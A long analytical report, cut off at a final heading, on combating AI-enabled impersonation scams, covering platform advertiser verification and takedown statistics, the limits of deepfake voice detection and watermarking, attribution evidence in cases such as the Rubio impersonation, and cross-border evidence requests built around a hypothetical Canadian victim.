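Advertiser verification means checking who is paying for an advertisement before it runs. It could make some takedowns unnecessary, and when a takedown is still needed, it gives police a name to start from. The best evidence comes from Taiwan, which required large platforms to verify all advertisers after a surge in investment scams. It told Meta that it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and complied.

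Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam advertisements then fell by 96 per cent and identity impersonation by 94 per cent. Meta found an immediate reduction of at most 29 per cent in its tests in places that required verification. The two measurements are compatible because Taiwan also introduced an AI scanner and a public reporting portal, and the ministry was describing a change over a year. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the effect of verification alone, though fraudsters may need time to react.

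Some of the harm also moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had selected. According to an internal Meta document, both the revenue and the harm shifted.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue. According to the documents, it could have introduced the measure in any country within six weeks but preferred to wait until a law required it. Meta disputes that it tried to stall regulation and says verification is "not a silver bullet". Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) sets a target of earning 90 per cent of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent. Meta says the rest will come from low-risk businesses.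 But a target based on revenue can leave out many small, new accounts, which are the easiest for a fraudster to discard.

A verified name can also be false or belong to someone other than the advertiser. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers used AI to forge documents for the company's identity checks. Advertisers could rent accounts from approved agencies, which is how the Reuters reporter placed his test advertisements.

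### What the removal figures measure

Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. It also took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres. In September 2026 it announced action against another 3.7 million scammers' accounts with help from Singapore police, according to AFP's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026). These totals cover scams of all kinds and do not separate out those that used AI.

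These figures also leave out whatever Meta missed. The 92 per cent is a share of the advertisements it removed, so a scam it never removed has no effect on the figure. A company that ignored most user reports would score better on this measure, because nearly all its removals would come from its own software.

According to the internal documents, Meta estimated in December 2024 that it was showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. That number counts each time an advertisement appears on a screen, so it cannot be compared directly with the 159 million removals. Meta estimated that these advertisements brought in about $7 billion a year. It also projected that 10.1 per cent of its 2024 revenue, roughly $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The larger sum includes advertisements for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, so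 not all of it is income from fraud.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to provide a corrected number. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. User reports are a better measure than removals because they reflect what users still see, but they depend on users recognising a scam and reporting it.

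Evidence from outside Meta is limited but unfavourable to the company. A British regulator found that Meta's platforms were involved in 54 per cent of payment scam losses in 2023. Singapore police said in early 2024 that more than 90 per cent of social media fraud victims there had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. Neither figure separates out AI-enabled scams, and both partly reflect Meta's size.

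Public searches are not a fully independent check either. Japanese regulators used Meta's Ad Library, a searchable archive of its advertisements, to see how common scams were. Meta's staff found out the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that appeared. Stone replied, correctly, that this removed the advertisements from Meta's platforms as well as the archive, but the people searching still saw a smaller share of scams than ordinary users did.

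### The June 2026 operation

On 3 June 2026, the US Justice Department announced the results of "Disruption Week", an operation against scam networks in Southeast Asia. According to its statement, which the IRS published as *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026), companies disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts and froze over $3.8 million in cryptocurrency. CyberPeace's *The World Is Rewriting the Rules Against Cyber-Enabled Transnational Crime* mistakenly gives the frozen amount as $3.8 billion.

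Americans reported losing more than $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, so the corrected amount of frozen money equals less than five hours of reported losses. The account total is better supported. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) reports 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups on Facebook and Instagram and another 20,000 Microsoft accounts, so nearly all of the total was Meta's.

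In their statements, the Justice Department reports seven arrests in Thailand and Meta reports 63, and neither explains the difference. Even the higher number is only one arrest for about 22,000 accounts.

The FBI and other agencies had given the companies information about specific targets, and the companies acted voluntarily under their own terms of service. The removals were fast partly because no court had to approve each one. Neither statement alleges that the networks used AI. A similar operation against West African networks followed in October, with 15 technology companies and police from ten countries, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026).

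### Can one country order a worldwide removal?

Courts can sometimes order a platform to remove content worldwide, but other countries may not enforce the order. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove defamatory content worldwide, within the limits of international law. In 2024 an Australian judge refused to extend an order requiring X to hide a video of a stabbing from users in every country. None of these cases involved AI-enabled fraud.

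A platform that receives an order from one country often blocks the content only for users in that country. Helen would do better to rely on the platform's own rules, which ban scams everywhere and allow it to delete the advertisement for everyone. If the platform refuses, a Canadian court order might help, since a US platform with staff and income in Canada has good reason to obey it, at least within Canada.

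### When removal gets in the way of an investigation

A platform can remove an impersonation within minutes of deciding to, but some of the evidence becomes harder to reach at the same time. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must keep a public archive showing each advertisement and who paid for it. Once a platform removes an advertisement for being illegal or breaking its rules, those details disappear from the archive. The platform may still hold them, but victims, journalists and banks can no longer look them up, and police need a preservation request followed by a legal order to get them. To preserve such evidence for investigators, India requires platforms to keep removed content and its associated records for 180 days.

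A takedown also alerts the operator. The DSA generally requires a platform to explain a removal to the user who posted the content, except for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. An authority that orders a removal can delay the explanation. Even without one, an operator whose advertisement vanishes will probably guess why, and may move the money, wipe the phones or switch to accounts that investigators have not found.

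Waiting also exposes more people to the advertisement each day. Not every part of the operation needs the same treatment. In Helen's case, police could ask the platform to preserve its records and then remove the advertisement immediately, because it reaches thousands of people and is likely to provide little further evidence. The adviser's chat account might be worth leaving up for a few hours if its logins could lead police to the operator, as long as somebody warns the people he is still talking to. If police have already mapped the linked accounts, the platform can close them all at the same time.

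### Mistaken removals and appeals

Platforms also remove honest accounts, and Meta would remove more of them if it lowered its 95 per cent threshold, however indefensible that threshold looks to Helen. If the software accurately gave each of 1,000 advertisers a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent, banning them all would stop about 900 fraudsters and shut out about 100 legitimate businesses. Meta's limits on enforcement counted lost revenue from both groups. According to an internal document, in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

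Very short deadlines raise the risk of error. Platforms in India have two or three hours to act, which leaves little time to work out whether a video is a scam, a parody or a news report about the scam. False complaints are also a danger, because a fraudster can report the real newsreader's page as the impostor.

The DSA gives users at least six months to challenge a removal through the platform's free complaints system, and the platform cannot decide the complaint by software alone. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, though its decision does not bind the platform. Australia's law protects a company from civil claims for up to 28 days while it investigates a suspected scam, if it acts proportionately and in good faith and promptly reverses a mistaken block. Domain owners have less protection because ICANN's contracts provide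 no standard appeal against a registrar's suspension for abuse. Suspending a business's domain usually disables its email as well as its website.

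## Identifying who is behind an impersonation

To charge anyone over Helen's loss, Canadian police have to connect the newsreader's advertisement, the adviser's messages and the cloned voice to a person. They can draw on five sources of evidence:

| Evidence | Level of attribution it usually reaches | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|
| The media file | The tool | Many people use the same tool |
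| Accounts and network infrastructure | The account or operator | False details and hidden internet addresses |
| AI provider records | The account or operator; sometimes a person or organisation | The provider sees only its own service |
| Money flows | A named account holder | The holder may be a mule or a laundering service |
| People and seized devices | A named person; occasionally a state | Police need physical access |

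### Is the recording synthetic?

A detector is a program that learns from examples of real and synthetic speech. It looks for traces that a voice generator leaves, often in details too fine to hear. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50 per cent.

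Calls remove many of these traces because calling software suppresses noise and compresses the sound. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, measured the effect by playing real and synthetic speech through seven platforms, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recording it at the other end. Heavy compression alone does similar damage, according to tests in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026):

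| Dataset | Error on original recordings | Error after processing | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTCFake | 5.4% | 13.8% | Calls on seven platforms |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3% | 8.0% | Compression to 12 kilobits per second |
| In-the-Wild | 8.3% | 25.1% | Compression to 12 kilobits per second |
| Fake-or-Real | 11.4% | 35.8% | Compression to 12 kilobits per second |

At 48 kilobits per second, most of the added error disappeared.

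The RTCFake row is a fairly favourable case, because the detector had trained on other recordings from the same collection. When Xue and colleagues trained it on public datasets instead, its error rate over the whole test was between 34 and 50 per cent, depending on the dataset. Training on matched recordings from before and after the calls cut the error on calls to 6.8 per cent. But in the compression study, detectors trained on speech processed by AI-based compressors came to associate signs of compression with fakes, so they may flag more genuine calls as fake.

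A 13.8 per cent error rate is a serious problem for a bank that screens calls. If 100 of 10,000 calls were fake, the detector would flag about 86 of the fakes and 1,365 of the genuine calls. The detector is more useful when police already have reason to suspect a particular call, but even then a fake call is only about six times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one.

People do not do much better. In the listening tests of *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), participants detected 61 to 66 per cent of fakes from commercial systems and from systems built on language models. Forensic voice examiners have more training, but they usually assess whether two recordings have the same speaker. They report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one person spoke in both recordings divided by its probability if two different people did.

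A good voice clone can pass a forensic speaker comparison. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, worked with two of the three examiners who routinely did forensic voice casework in the Czech Republic. One recognised all 16 genuine Czech sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 fake ones, which were made entirely with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service. The other caught all 16 fakes but called 11 of the 16 genuine sentences synthetic. When the first examiner ran the usual forensic comparison on the Czech recordings, two of the four clones made entirely with ElevenLabs received likelihood ratios of 14.9 and 32.7 in favour of the same speaker, within the range for genuine recordings. The examiner did not flag either as synthetic.

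The examiner knew that some recordings were fake, which examiners normally wouldn't know in casework. But a test of one examiner on 20 recordings can show only that this mistake happens, not how often. The ElevenLabs samples also date from 2024, and newer clones are probably harder to catch.

In Helen's case, comparing the cloned voice with the newsreader's real voice could produce evidence against the newsreader, but could not identify the operator, whose own voice may not be in the recording.

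### Watermarks and signed records

A generator can mark its own output, which reduces the need to guess which tool made a file. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file. The record can show which tool made the file and when, and the signature lets software detect later changes. But a screenshot or format conversion can remove the record. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a pattern in the image or sound itself, so it can survive some of these changes, but it usually carries less information.

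OpenAI has used both for images since May 2026 and added SynthID to supported audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reports that ElevenLabs has announced it will adopt SynthID too, and that EU law requires AI providers to mark their output from August 2026.

Audio watermarks survive ordinary compression fairly well, but they are weaker against neural codecs, which use AI to compress speech and then regenerate it. In the tests in *DuraMark* (2026), a system called WavMark failed against most such processing, and two others, AudioSeal and Timbre, gave unstable results. DuraMark itself kept a detection rate above 95 per cent. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports promising results from training a watermark against two efficient codecs, even when it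 was tested on different ones. These laboratory results for particular systems do not establish how well SynthID would survive a fraudster's attempts to remove it.

A watermark is good evidence of which tool made a file, but a missing one is much weaker evidence that no AI tool was used, because the file may have lost its mark or come from an unmarked product. Helen's operator cloned the voice with an open-weight model, so he could have switched off any watermarking. Even a positive result identifies only the tool, and OpenAI warns that its public checker does not identify who created a file or why.

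### Matching a voice to a model

Without a watermark, analysts can try to identify a generator by its characteristic sound. Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, trained a classifier on MLAAD v9, a collection of synthetic speech from 140 systems in 51 languages. After the researchers merged versions of the same system, it identified the right one of 110 known classes 99.76 per cent of the time. They also tested it on voices from systems it had not been trained on. When set to catch 95 per cent of these, it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of voices from known systems as unknown. On an older version of the collection, its accuracy on unknown systems was 89 per cent.

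These results come from clean files. The researchers left real-world recordings and deliberate evasion to future work, but even smaller changes can prevent a match. Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models*, tested four speech generators under controlled conditions. Their score for matching a voice to its generator was about 0.98, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned the generators on a second speaker, as someone might do to clone a voice. With only the original versions for comparison, the score fell to between 0.34 and 0.66, depending on the method. Replacing the component that produces the final sound wave lowered the score to between 0.55 and 0.63. They did not test cloning from a short clip, which leaves the model unchanged and may be easier to match.

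Even if an analyst proves which model made the newsreader's voice, many people may have used it. If 200,000 have, any of them could have made the recording. For a commercial service, the next step is to ask the company which account generated it. An open-weight model has no such records, but finding it on a suspect's computer would somewhat strengthen other evidence.

### Accounts and network traces

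Two accounts probably have the same operator if they share something that strangers rarely share, such as a recovery phone number, a payment card or a device identifier. Investigators also compare login times and internet addresses, and check whether several fake websites use the same server. The rarity of the shared feature matters most, because thousands of unrelated customers may use one hosting company, while a private recovery number is likely to belong to one person or team.

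Language and working hours are weaker clues. In a case from February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that had drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and worked mostly during mainland business hours. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's internet address. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely" originated in China. The inference is reasonable, but Singapore also uses simplified characters and has the same time zone, and a careful impostor could imitate both habits.

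Police usually need subscriber records from a phone or internet company to link an account to a person. If the impersonator registered with a stolen identity, those records may lead police to the person whose identity was stolen.

### AI provider records

An AI provider's logs can contain evidence that no other company has. In Helen's case, the French company's records could show the operator asking for a fund licence, rejecting the first version and requesting a more official seal. If the licence in the log matches the image on Helen's phone, the account is directly linked to the fraud against her. The earlier drafts would also help prove that whoever used the account meant to deceive.

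Prompts may reveal who the users are. In a Cambodian scam case, OpenAI found users who described themselves as scam workers, including one who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. But users can lie or exaggerate in prompts, and several people may share a login.

### Money flows

Tracing payments can identify an impersonator because banks and regulated exchanges have to identify their customers. A Florida case shows how useful this can be. According to Newsroom America's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months for AI Voice Impersonation* (2026), David Anthony Sanchez posed as the online streamer N3ON to convince the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that N3ON would promote it. He set up accounts in the streamer's name, signed agreements and sent a recording that used an AI-generated imitation of the streamer's voice. The victims sent about $260,000 in cryptocurrency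 to accounts Sanchez controlled, and he converted much of it into dollars.

A Port St. Lucie man pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and a federal judge sentenced him to 47 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Neither offence requires the use of AI. Because he pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to prove at trial that the voice was synthetic.

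Cross-border cases are usually harder. Helen's money passed through an account in Singapore whose owner may have used forged papers or been a money mule. Prosecutors would need to prove that the owner knew about the fraud, or find out who instructed the owner. Payments can also support attribution to a state, for example if officials paid the operators.

### People and seized devices

A seized computer can link the other evidence. It may contain the voice model, the clip of the newsreader that the operator copied, the adviser's open chat account and the keys to the wallet. A file on it may have the same hash as one Helen received. Investigators still have to prove who used the machine, which may be difficult in a scam centre where several people share a desk in shifts. Fingerprints, personal logins or security footage can help.

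Witnesses can explain things the machines cannot show, including who gave the orders and who kept the profits. A worker can describe a manager whose name appears in no account, although prosecutors should check the story against other evidence if the worker expects leniency or payment. Orders from officials, or testimony from people who received them, would also be among the best evidence that a state directed an operation. In Helen's case, nearly all of this evidence is in the building in Cambodia, which Canadian police cannot search.

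### Combining weak clues

Likelihood ratios can also show how several pieces of evidence combine. Suppose police suspect one man of running the fraud against Helen. They start with odds of 1 to 4 that he did, a probability of 20 per cent, and then find three more pieces of evidence. Each likelihood ratio below is how many times more probable the finding is if he ran the fraud than if he did not. All the figures are invented.

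| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| He downloaded the voice model that analysts matched to the newsreader's voice | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Helen's money and his own pass through the same crypto wallet | 20 | 15 to 1 |
| He is online at the hours when the adviser writes | 2 | 30 to 1 |

Odds of 30 to 1 are a probability of about 97 per cent. Most of the change in the odds comes from the wallet. This assumes that a guilty man would be 20 times more likely than an innocent one to have used the wallet involved in the fraud.

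Then police learn that the wallet belongs to a laundering service with many customers. An innocent man could easily have used it, so the wallet's likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2. This lowers the final odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

The probability that he is guilty also depends on the starting odds. If police had picked him out of 1,000 equally plausible people, the original three findings would raise it to only about 11 per cent. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the findings are independent of each other, both if he is guilty and if he is innocent, so two clues from the same login record should not count as separate findings.

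### "Likely" and beyond reasonable doubt

US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" for 95 to 99 per cent. They report their confidence in the underlying evidence separately. On that scale, the judgement about the man in the example drops from "almost certain" to "likely" when police learn who owns the wallet. Companies that publish threat reports use similar words but do not have to follow the same scale.

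A judgement of "likely" may be enough to warn the public or choose which lead to follow, but a conviction in Canada or the United States requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to express that standard as a percentage, although Canada's Supreme Court has placed it much closer to absolute certainty than to the balance of probabilities. Convicting people at the 97 per cent in the example would convict about one innocent man for every 30 guilty ones, if the estimates were accurate. That figure also covers only whether he ran the fraud, while prosecutors must prove every element of the offence, including intent.

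### Evidence that a court can test

Whether evidence is admissible is a separate question from whether it is convincing. A Canadian prosecutor who offers Helen's exported chat needs some evidence that it is what it purports to be, such as her testimony and the custody record. That threshold is lower than the one for expert opinion, where judges look especially closely at the reliability of new scientific methods. In US federal courts, a judge may consider whether anyone has tested a method and what its error rate is.

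A voice detector's error rate could be hard to state, since it might be 5 per cent on a clean file and several times higher once the audio has passed through a call. Malinka and colleagues argue that examiners should use detector scores in their opinions only if somebody has validated and calibrated the detector for conditions like those in the case. Otherwise, they say, the examiner should report the recording's origin as inconclusive. A defendant whose real voice is on a recording may also use this uncertainty to claim that somebody cloned it.

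Secret evidence is hard for a defendant to challenge because he has not seen it. In Canada, a Federal Court judge can keep sensitive material secret or allow disclosure of a summary, and the trial judge can halt the case if the trial would be unfair without the material. Under a comparable US procedure for classified information, the government may have to choose between disclosing the material and dropping a charge. Investigators therefore often treat intelligence as a lead and look for ordinary records that establish the same facts.

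A provider's public statement that two accounts "belong to the same network" gives a court little to test. Prosecutors will usually need the underlying logs and somebody who can explain how the provider collected them. The defence may ask how the provider linked the accounts and how often its method is wrong. The provider may resist because a full answer would help fraudsters avoid detection. A judge can restrict who sees the answer, but if the defence cannot test an essential link at all, the judge may exclude the evidence or give it little weight.

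### The Rubio impersonation

In mid-June 2025, somebody created an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used it to pose as the US Secretary of State. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* attributes these details to a State Department cable.

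The cable attributes the messages to an "unknown actor" who used AI-generated text and voice and "likely aimed" to gain access to information or accounts. The department found that the messages were synthetic, but no forensic test of the voicemails appears to be public. The Signal display name does little to identify the sender, since users can choose any name.

The Rubio impersonation did not require a foreign intelligence service, although its targets might suggest one. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told Hudson and Natanson that 15 to 20 seconds of audio would be enough to clone the voice (*AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*). A US official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

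The same cable also describes an email campaign that began in April 2025, which industry partners had linked to a cyber actor associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Someone posed as an invented State Department official to get into the Gmail accounts of researchers, activists and others. CBS News describes this campaign as unrelated to the Rubio case, so the link to Russia is not evidence of who impersonated Rubio.

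In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior US officials in AI voice messages since April. It did not immediately answer when asked whether the senders were ordinary criminals or were linked to a state, according to techpartner.news' *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*. By December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced such activity back to 2023 but still named nobody. Some of the impostors asked for overseas wire transfers, which fits ordinary fraud at least as well as espionage.

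The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security was investigating the Rubio messages in July 2025. No agency appears to have publicly identified or charged anyone since. The public evidence is limited to one Signal account and a general finding that AI was used. It does not identify a program, person or state.

### OpenAI's case on Chinese law enforcement

OpenAI made a much more ambitious attribution in February 2026, when it said it had banned a ChatGPT account "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user had asked for help with reports on covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics, which the user called "cyber special operations". Some of the reported tactics involved impersonation. The case falls outside fraud because the aim was intimidation and influence, but it shows how much investigators can learn from a provider's records.

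In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned an unusual hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found in small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onwards.

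This user had drafted a similar plan before the posts that OpenAI found. That is better evidence than a matching hashtag alone, because someone who had only read about the campaign could have described it afterwards. The match still does not establish who posted the content, and OpenAI says the content it found online did not appear to come from its own models.

Its other claims have very different degrees of support:

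| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The user sought a plan against Takaichi and later edited a report on the campaign | OpenAI's own records | Strong |
| A campaign like the one in the report took place | Matching hashtags, memes and account dates | Strong, although the public evidence covers only part of it |
| The user was associated with Chinese law enforcement | OpenAI's statement, without the identifying records | Credible, but outsiders cannot check it |
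| Hundreds of staff ran thousands of fake accounts | Mainly the user's reports | Plausible, not independently confirmed |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | The user's account | Unconfirmed; OpenAI does not allege AI use |
| Operators forged US court documents to get a platform to remove content | A security official's words, as the user reported them | Unconfirmed; OpenAI does not allege AI use |

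OpenAI also connected the user's reports to an older operation. The user described a website that published dissidents' personal information under the title "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase appeared on a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. This connection strengthens the case, but OpenAI's attribution rests partly on Meta's, so the two should not count as fully independent findings.

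OpenAI draws a conclusion about the state from these records, saying the available evidence "suggests" that Chinese law enforcement is carrying out a large strategy to suppress dissent. That seems the best explanation of the records and the matching activity, though an official writing status reports may have exaggerated the results for a superior. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot prove or disprove everything the user wrote.

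A prosecutor would need to know the user's identity, which OpenAI has not made public, and what the user did beyond editing reports. China's legal responsibility would depend on the user's official role or on who directed the work. OpenAI didn't need any of this information to ban the account because the user's own prompts showed a breach of its rules.

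## Obtaining evidence held in another country

OpenAI could ban accounts using records it already had. Canadian police who want to charge somebody over Helen's loss have to get such records from companies abroad, in a form that a court will accept. They usually do this through a request for mutual legal assistance (MLA), but the evidence is often gone before the request is completed.

### One request, from Canada to the United States

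Suppose police want the private messages and login records of the page that ran the newsreader's advertisement. The platform is American, and Canada has a mutual assistance treaty with the United States.

A detective and a prosecutor draft the request together. It must state who is investigating, what happened, which accounts matter, what dates the records should cover and why the investigators need them. The draft goes to the International Assistance Group in Ottawa, Canada's central authority for sending and receiving mutual legal assistance (MLA) requests. Its lawyers check the draft against the treaty and send it to their counterparts at the U.S. Justice Department's Office of International Affairs in Washington.

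US law protects messages more strongly than login records. To get the messages, a US prosecutor must show a federal judge probable cause, which roughly means a fair chance that the account contains evidence of a crime. Requests can stall at this step if the detective has described the fraud well but hasn't explained why this account is likely to hold evidence of it. Officials in Washington then send questions back through Ottawa, and the request is on hold until the answers arrive.

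Once a judge signs the warrant, US officials serve it on the platform, whose lawyers can object that it is too broad. The platform gives the data to US officials, who check it against the warrant and send it to Ottawa, usually with a certificate that the records are authentic. Ottawa then passes the data to the detective. A request for the French AI provider's records would follow a similar path, but it would probably need to be translated, and a French prosecutor or investigating judge would order the company to produce the records.

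The requested state can refuse. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is not yet in force, but its grounds for refusal are fairly typical. The text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), lets a state decline if:

- the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or the matter is trivial;
- its own authorities could not lawfully take the same step in a similar domestic case;
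- helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests;
- it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish someone for their politics, religion, ethnic origin or a similar characteristic.

A state may not refuse because of bank secrecy. It must give reasons for a refusal, and it may postpone its help if helping now would interfere with its own investigation. Helen's case should qualify for help, since fraud is a crime nearly everywhere and C$60,000 is not trivial, though officials may handle murder and terrorism cases first. A hostile government can also ignore a request.

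The best-known figures on delay are old. In 2013, a White House review group estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A year later, the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee described six to 24 months as the norm. More recent evidence is less precise. Fathima's *Across Nations, Across Identities* cites a 2025 INTERPOL report on Africa as evidence that requests can take months. Averages also tend to leave out requests that police gave up on. There seems to be no reliable worldwide figure for the backlog.

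### The faster routes

Police have several ways to avoid some of this delay. "Account details" below means the customer's name, contact and payment information.

| Route | Who may ask | Which data | Deadline | Main safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour police contact points | Police in participating states | Mostly preservation and leads | None for disclosure | Local law; a formal request for the data itself | Operating |
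| Voluntary disclosure by US companies | Foreign police | Account details and login records | None | The company's own review | Lawful but optional |
| Emergency disclosure | Police, sometimes through a US agency | Can include messages | None; often hours | Danger of death or serious injury | Operating |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Britain and Australia, from US companies; the US in return | Messages, account details, live interception | Set in the order | Serious crime; independent review; no targeting of people in the US | In force since 2022 and 2024 |
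| EU e-Evidence rules | Judges in 26 EU states; prosecutors for account details | Stored data of all kinds | 10 days; 8 hours in an emergency | Minimum seriousness for messages; notice to the company's host state | Apply since 18 August 2026 |
| Budapest Convention | Its 82 parties | Stored data, through MLA | None for disclosure | Domestic law; proportionality; grounds for refusal | In force since 2004 |
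| Second Additional Protocol | Its parties | Account details directly from companies; traffic data through authorities | 30 days for a direct request | States can demand notice or opt out of direct requests | Needs five ratifications; had two in early 2025 |

The contact points work best for preservation. A French officer may be able to tell a Canadian colleague which company to approach, but normally cannot send the prompts. The Canadians can use the tip as a lead and formally request the records.

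US law lets a company give foreign police account details and login records without a court order, but generally not messages, except in an emergency. Losing one's savings does not count as an emergency, although a request for help from a captive worker in a scam centre might. In 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked police email accounts to send companies fake emergency requests, so a careful company has to check who is asking.

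The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, makes US companies produce data they control even if they store it abroad. It also allows agreements under which another country's authorities can send orders directly to US companies without going through a US judge. Under its agreement, Britain had sent more than 20,000 orders by October 2024. Nearly all were for live interception, so the total is little evidence of how well the agreement works for obtaining old records in fraud cases. Canada opened negotiations in 2022 but does not appear to have an agreement in force. Such an agreement would not give Canada access to a French company's records.

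The EU's e-Evidence rules would help if Helen lived in Madrid. A Spanish judge could order the French AI provider to hand over the operator's prompts within ten days, if the rules cover the company. For messages and most traffic data, the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the French authorities would normally have the same ten days to object. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

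Canadian police cannot issue these orders. US companies that serve European customers can receive them, but US law may forbid those companies to hand over messages. The EU and the United States have been negotiating an agreement to resolve this conflict. The rules have applied for less than four months, too short a time to show whether companies meet the deadlines.

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, had 82 parties in August 2026, including the United States and Canada, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* (2026). France is also a party, but Singapore and Cambodia are not. The treaty requires parties to help one another "to the widest extent possible" (quoted in a United Nations compilation of treaty texts) and covers electronic evidence of any crime, but it sets no deadline for handing the evidence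 over.

The Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, would set deadlines for handing over some data. Police could ask a company in another member state directly for account details. If the company did not answer within 30 days, police could ask its government to enforce the request. The UN convention has no equivalent. An article on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh acknowledges that this makes the older treaty "competitive". But the protocol may not be in force yet, since only Serbia and Japan had ratified it by early 2025.

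### Three requests and a 90-day log

The evidence against Helen's operator might be spread across three companies. The US platform's account records might show that the adviser's replies came through a French AI service, and the French company's customer file might contain a Thai phone number. The Thai phone company's logs could then show roughly where the phone was, and perhaps which building the operator worked in.

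Each company keeps its customer file for years but deletes its logs after 90 days. Each mutual legal assistance (MLA) request takes 180 days and reaches the company only in the last month. Police send the first request on day 0, the day of the operator's last login.

| | One request after another | Preserve at the platform, then ask one after another | Preserve at all three and ask in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
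| Platform's logs | Gone on day 90 | Reach police on day 180 | Reach police on day 180 |
| AI provider's logs | Gone on day 90; request leaves on day 180 | Gone on day 90; request leaves on day 180 | Reach police on day 210 |
| Phone company's logs | Gone on day 90; request leaves on day 360 | Gone on day 90; request leaves on day 360 | Reach police on day 210 |
| Last answer | Day 540 | Day 540 | Day 210 |

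In the first column, police wait 18 months for three customer files, which may all contain false names. They lose even the platform's logs, because the company deletes them two months before it learns of the request. A preservation request on day 1 saves those logs but not the other two companies' logs, because police have not yet identified those companies.

The last column assumes that police learn the names of all three companies within 20 days, ask for preservation at once and send the two remaining MLA requests on day 30. This is optimistic because the platform would have to disclose the account details voluntarily, the French authorities would have to pass on the phone number as a lead, and each request would need enough evidence to satisfy a different legal system. Parallel requests without preservation would be faster, but all the logs would still be gone.

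Even if renewed, a US preservation request made on day 1 expires on day 181, one day after the platform's logs reach police. Answering a single question from US officials about probable cause could take up that day. The Budapest and UN conventions both address this problem by requiring that, once the formal request arrives, the data stay preserved until the requested state decides on it.

### What the UN convention would change

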